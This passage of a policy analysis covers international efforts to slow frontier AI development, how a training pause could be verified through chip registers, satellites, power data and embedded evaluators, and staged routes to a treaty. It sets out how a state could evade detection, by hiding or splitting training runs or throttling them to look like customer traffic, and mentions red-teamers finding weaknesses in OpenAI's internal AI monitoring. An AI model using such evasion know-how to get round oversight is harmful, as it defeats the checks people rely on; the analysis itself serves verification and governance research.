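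There is more competition over where the work should happen. Finland and Norway lean towards a UN institution, Macron towards a framework that includes companies, Burnham towards the G20, and China towards the UN and an organisation of its own. The Center on International Cooperation hopes that the coalitions and the US–China deal might eventually come together in the UN's processes. Russia's draft in November shows how that can fail, since European states voted against it partly to protect one UN process from another. Each additional venue also takes up diplomats' time, which is scarcest in small countries.

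The danger for a training standard is that these efforts will define the same thing differently. If the Paris signatories classify an escaped agent as a serious incident and the US–China channel covers only physical damage, a company could comply with the first and report nothing under the second. The texts are still vague enough for their sponsors to avoid this. A single definition of a reportable incident would suit nearly all of them, and the British institute could include one in the standards it publishes before Miami.

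A pause can't be built from these texts in the same way, because they contain so little to extend. The only relevant parts are the Call's unspecified capability thresholds and the Paris promise that developers can interrupt a run. A sponsor could combine them by naming a threshold at which the companies that signed in Paris would use the mechanism they have promised to build. The pause would still be conditional, and it would cover only two of the leading American developers and none of the Chinese ones. Both companies have said they want others to slow down with them.

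## Checking conduct and moving towards firmer rules

A government that promises to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to check whether they have. The declarations of 2026 give nobody a right to enter a data centre, so a coalition would have to rely on what companies disclose and what others can discover from outside. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would keep about 29,000 H100 chips busy for 100 days. At about 1.4 kW each, including servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 40 MW, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

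### What outsiders can see

Company reports are the easiest source to get and the weakest. Developers publish risk reports but rarely reveal how much compute a model took. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. When Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed pre-training for its next model, the public had to rely on the company's own statement.

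Chip sales are a better guide to who could carry out a large run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, gives a location for just 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those are as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 29,000 chips each.

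Satellite images can reveal large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A 40 MW site should therefore be easy to find, unless somebody hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the 10 MW detection threshold comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites.

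A cheat could split a large training run between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that training across distant data centres will become practical for a determined state. Even if splitting the run increased the number of chips needed by 30%, eight sites with about 4,700 chips each would be enough, and each site would draw less than 7 MW.

The other difficulty is that a useful cap has to fall as methods improve, which makes it harder to check by satellite. The cap might need to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP within two years. A run of that size needs only about 800 chips for 100 days. The chips would draw 1.1 MW, and their air-cooled equipment would look like that of a hospital or supermarket.

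Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. An outsider also needs the power company's cooperation, which a state hiding a training run would block. A government might not use the public grid at all. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more.

### Why seeing a data centre does not reveal what it computes

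The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same in each case. Power use can help distinguish training from other work, because training tends to keep chips busier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which training uses 40% of the chips' capacity and serving customers uses 20%. A developer could disguise training by slowing it until it also used 20%. Training would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a government might well accept.

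If the operator cooperates, inspectors can ask what else the chips were doing. In 100 days, a data centre with 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours available, and a run at the cap takes about 69 million. An operator that could prove other uses for 72% of its chip-hours would show that the run did not happen there. But the unexplained hours at several sites could add up to a run, so all large sites would have to open their records. Proving what the chips did would also mean repeating samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Building one could take years.

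Employees already know what their data centre is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

A non-binding text could make whistleblowing easier. States could promise asylum to people who report secret training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that leaders publicly declare covert frontier development a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. An engineer could then cite the declaration when refusing to take part. But whistleblowers probably face much greater risks in China than in the United States, so American officials might fear that the scheme would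 mostly expose their own companies.

Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without anyone's permission. However, a government that learns from a spy about a secret training run may not want to show its evidence, and other coalition members would struggle to check the accusation. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own means of monitoring and forbade the other to interfere. A declaration on AI could ask states to show the same restraint and to promise not to hide large data centres from satellites.

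### What is ready and what needs development

The 2025 study of verification mechanisms assumes that a government may spend billions of dollars on cheating. Its estimates of how soon each method could be ready are rough, but they show which methods a coalition could use now and which still need to be invented.

| Method | Time needed | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under a year | Who has enough chips for a large run |
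| Satellite images | Under a year | Large data centres, including ones under construction |
| Inspections and chip counts | Under a year | Whether declared chips are still in place |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Under a year | Many kinds of breach |
| Comparing chips' power use with a known pattern | Under two years | Whether they are doing approved work |
| Secure monitoring devices added to existing chips | One to three years | What the chips are computing |
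| New chips with stronger built-in security | Two to five years | The same, with less outside equipment |

Most of the verification methods that are ready depend more on permission than on technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one promising option that requires physical access but no new chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. The chips could still generate text for customers, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. The restriction would also hinder some permitted work, such as producing video.

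*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspections could start now, but that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Rival governments would want the highest level of assurance, which is designed to detect active deception, but research on AI audits cited in the paper describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the longer term. They think states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. But it will probably remain possible to evade the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

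A training standard needs less checking than a pause does. Checking that a developer has tested a model requires seeing the tests and confirming that they were run on the right model, while checking a pause requires showing that no large run is happening anywhere.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan includes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. He called them the key step for verifying any promise to pace development and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

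Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted information.

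Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against such commercial ties.

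OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, but METR's published work there has been narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

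The practice is spreading but remains voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The first four had taken part in a pilot earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

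Six evaluators may be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, as saying that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement as the oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since six evaluators can learn far more than outsiders and still miss a lot.

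### Could evaluators confirm a pause to a rival government?

Evaluators can confirm a pause more easily than a model's safety. An evaluator who can see a company's computing schedule and talk to its staff would probably notice a run on tens of thousands of chips. The evaluator could then report, without revealing trade secrets, that no run above the cap had started. Anthropic's refusal to share its models' design would not prevent this, because evaluators can count chip-hours without knowing the design.

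The Chinese government might still not believe the report, because METR is an American organisation that Anthropic chose and voluntarily gave access. METR can also assess only companies that let it in, so a clean report on Anthropic would not rule out a secret government project. The US government would have the same doubts about evaluators that a Chinese developer had chosen. All the companies that UA.News lists as signing the White House accord are American.

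Evaluators from a country that both governments trust, perhaps Singapore, could work in American and Chinese companies on the same terms. Each government would worry that the evaluators might steal secrets or lose them to hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. For now, embedded evaluators could reassure the public and allied governments, but a rival would probably weigh their reports alongside its own intelligence.

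### How companies kept earlier promises

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit the following February. METR's list of published policies, released two days before that summit opened, included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, so at least half of the 16 met the deadline.

The content of the policies was weaker. In the 2025 study of safety frameworks, even the best scored only 50% on whether the developer would halt if its safeguards proved insufficient. These scores measure what the documents promise, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy.

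The evidence on companies' conduct is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite reports up to 2024 that leading companies had fallen short of promises to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed out products. Google released a model in 2025 before publishing its safety report, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. But in August 2026 OpenAI paused for two weeks, partly because its next model might have cyberattack abilities. This is perhaps the closest any company has come to doing what it promised in Seoul.

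Companies seem to keep promises best when the promise has a deadline and produces something the public can see. They are less reliable when they have to judge for themselves whether a model has become too dangerous, because admitting it would cost them money. A coalition should therefore ask for reports on training runs by set dates and leave as few judgements as possible to developers.

### The steps from soft to firm rules

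Regular reporting is the easiest place to start. Every six months, each government could publish its number of data centres above 10 MW, the size of the largest training run on its territory and its count of serious incidents. Using the same format each time would make changes easy to see. A non-binding text could also ask governments to answer one another's questions quickly. The MIRI draft treaty gives a state five days to explain a suspicious activity, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

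Review meetings give governments a reason to prepare those reports and a chance to change the rules. Parties to the treaty against biological weapons meet every five years and use the meetings to add non-binding measures, because they rarely amend the treaty itself. The MIRI draft calls for reviews every three years, but at the recent rate, training compute would grow 125-fold in that time. With meetings every six months, it would grow about 2.2-fold between reviews.

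Governments can then write parts of the text into national law, as the EU, California and New York have done with some reporting rules. In his November essay, Amodei called Anthropic's own measures first steps towards following his proposed legislation and said he hoped to formalise them. A company that already admits evaluators has less reason to oppose a law requiring it to do so, and may want the law to bind its competitors too.

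Government purchasing rules and market conditions can pressure developers that refuse to take part. A government could buy AI only from companies that admit evaluators, but refusing would cost the largest developers little, because even the Pentagon's contracts are small compared with their civilian sales.

Chip exports offer a stronger incentive. Baker and colleagues suggest that if others could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries. That would give buyers a reason to accept monitoring long before any treaty required it, and chipmakers a commercial reason to support it.

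A treaty would come last. It would create legal duties and could establish a permanent body of inspectors. Governments would find it easier to sign if they had already spent a few years reporting to one another and testing verification methods.

### The staged agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes six stages leading from the present situation to its full treaty and beyond. The paper presents this sequence as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The sequence starts with the United States and China and gradually adds other countries.

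| Stage | Main steps | What a non-binding text could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint US–China declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; first efforts to track chips; research on verification | Nearly all of it |
| 2 | Secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems, advance notice of large training runs | Nearly all of it |
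| 3 | Talks on banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and restricting research; trials of methods for checking chip use | The trials and voluntary limits |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect | Wording and a tested reporting format |
| 5 | Work on aligning superintelligence and preparing society for it | Joint research |
| 6 | Superintelligence, once states know how to build it safely | Very little |

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles part of stage two. But the two governments have not agreed to warn each other of training runs or made a joint promise about cyberattacks. Stage two also includes voluntary disclosures by more countries about their data centres and large models. Signatories of the Call for Control could start making these disclosures now, without waiting for the United States and China.

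The step from stage three to stage four is huge. The treaty would let members sabotage a violator's AI projects and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A state can leave a non-binding text whenever it likes, but to leave the treaty it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Governments that are happy to exchange reports might never accept these terms, even after years of practice.

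Satellites could never enforce the treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, since even 100 H100s and their cooling equipment fit in a 12-metre container. Members would have to track chips after they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that production is concentrated enough to make this possible. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory they need. But every year without tracking adds to the stock of chips that somebody would later have to find. A shared chip register is therefore probably the most useful thing a non-binding text could start, even if its members never agree on a treaty.

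### Do weak texts lead to strong ones or replace them?

Some critics think a weak declaration can do more harm than none. Leaders have limited time and public attention for AI, and signing a declaration lets them say they have acted. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that rules without enforcement are ignored and enforcement without verification encourages secret evasion. On this view, campaigners should save their political strength for a binding agreement with inspections.

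The Paris summit and the UN talks on a cloning treaty give the critics some support. The summit was meant to define common red lines but produced a statement mostly about other subjects, and the cloning talks ended in an ambiguous declaration. Relying on evaluators carries a similar risk. According to NDTV, AI companies present them as a way to keep advancing safely without slowing down. If governments accept that argument, they could treat the people best placed to verify a pause as a reason not to have one. Amodei, however, wants both evaluators and a slower pace.

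Other soft rules did become firmer. The pause in nuclear testing sustained the talks that produced a partial ban in 1963, and the biologists' 1974 request led to official guidelines within two years. The OECD's non-binding definition of AI became part of European law. Even the steps towards MIRI's proposed strict treaty begin with a declaration.

Nobody can know how these cases would have gone without the non-binding texts, so the cases cannot settle the question. But where rules did become firmer, somebody with power over the activity wanted them to, whether the nuclear governments themselves, the agencies that paid for research, or European legislators. The states negotiating over cloning disagreed about what to ban, so their declaration looks more like a result of weak political will than a cause of it.

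The critics' best point is that long talks on a vague declaration would use up diplomats' attention while the largest training runs kept growing. A coalition can reduce this problem by choosing a short text with a date for the next decision, and by pressing for national laws while the talks continue. It should also avoid describing a promise to share reports as a pause.

### Signs that a coalition has stalled

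A coalition can look active long after it has stopped making progress. These are some of the signs to watch for:

- More states sign, but no developer postpones a training run, makes one smaller or changes how it tests models. New members without frontier developers can hide this for years.
- The largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year. Published figures can mislead here, because a flat line may only mean that companies have stopped disclosing their compute.
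- Review meetings produce another declaration instead of comparing members' reports, or several governments send no report at all.
- A year after signing, no member has changed a law, a purchasing rule or a condition for selling AI in its market.
- The compute threshold has not changed since the text was written, even though better methods now achieve much more with the same compute.
- Companies narrow their evaluators' access, or evaluators object to more and more redactions.
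- The deadline for the United States and China to join passes, and the other members simply extend it.
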